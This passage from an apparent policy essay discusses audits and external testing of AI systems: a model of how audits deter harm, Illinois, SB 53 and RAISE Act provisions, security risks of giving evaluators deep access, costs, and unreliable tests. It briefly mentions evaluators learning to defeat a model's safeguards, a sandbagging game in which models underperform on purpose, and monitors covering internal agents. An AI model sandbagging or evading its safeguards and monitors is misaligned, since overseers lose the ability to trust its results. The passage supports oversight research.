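That reassuring result depends heavily on customers seeing how much harm the vendor prevents, so that they monitor less only when the product has become safer. If they could see only an audit certificate, they might monitor less because of it, even if the audit was poor and the product was no safer.

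The model also takes Δ as given. Its auditor doesn't cut her effort when internal controls improve, depend on the vendor's records or worry about losing a client, all of which weakened detection in the earlier audit games. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little to Δ.

Harm falls to zero because the model assumes that each unit of effort removes the same amount of risk until none is left. If each unit instead removed a fixed share of the remaining risk, harm would shrink without reaching zero. Δ measures exposure to penalties and isn't a probability, so Δ = 1 doesn't mean that audits catch everything. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the effect of any real law.

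In their terms, documents that the developer controls make a system more auditable, while testing that a regulator controls raises Δ. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly do the former. The Illinois audit falls between the two, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois law forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want the developer to hire them again next year.

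### Security, cost and immature tests

Deeper access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can retrain a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help someone work out its size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one developer to another.

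Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. An interface can let evaluators analyse a model's internals without giving them a copy of it. Temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms already protect secrets in other industries. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also looks for ways to make deeper access secure. But some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

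The objection that outside testing burdens developers is harder to answer. Staff have to set up the safeguards and supervise evaluators, and 20 business days of testing can delay a release by a month. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Common standards would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person would save staff time, but neither would shorten the tests. The Illinois Act does exempt smaller companies from the audit, and the Code lets them ask the AI Office for help.

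A developer could also object that the tests are too unreliable to have legal consequences, and the false accusations in the sandbagging game support this. Charnock and colleagues reply that more time and information should reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. The Code requires tests that are at least "state-of-the-art", which avoids locking in today's methods.

Auditors can already check some things without relying on the science of testing models, such as whether a developer ran the evaluations it promised or whether its monitor covers every internal agent. They may settle for these checks because they are easier. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors, but the Illinois Act doesn't create one.
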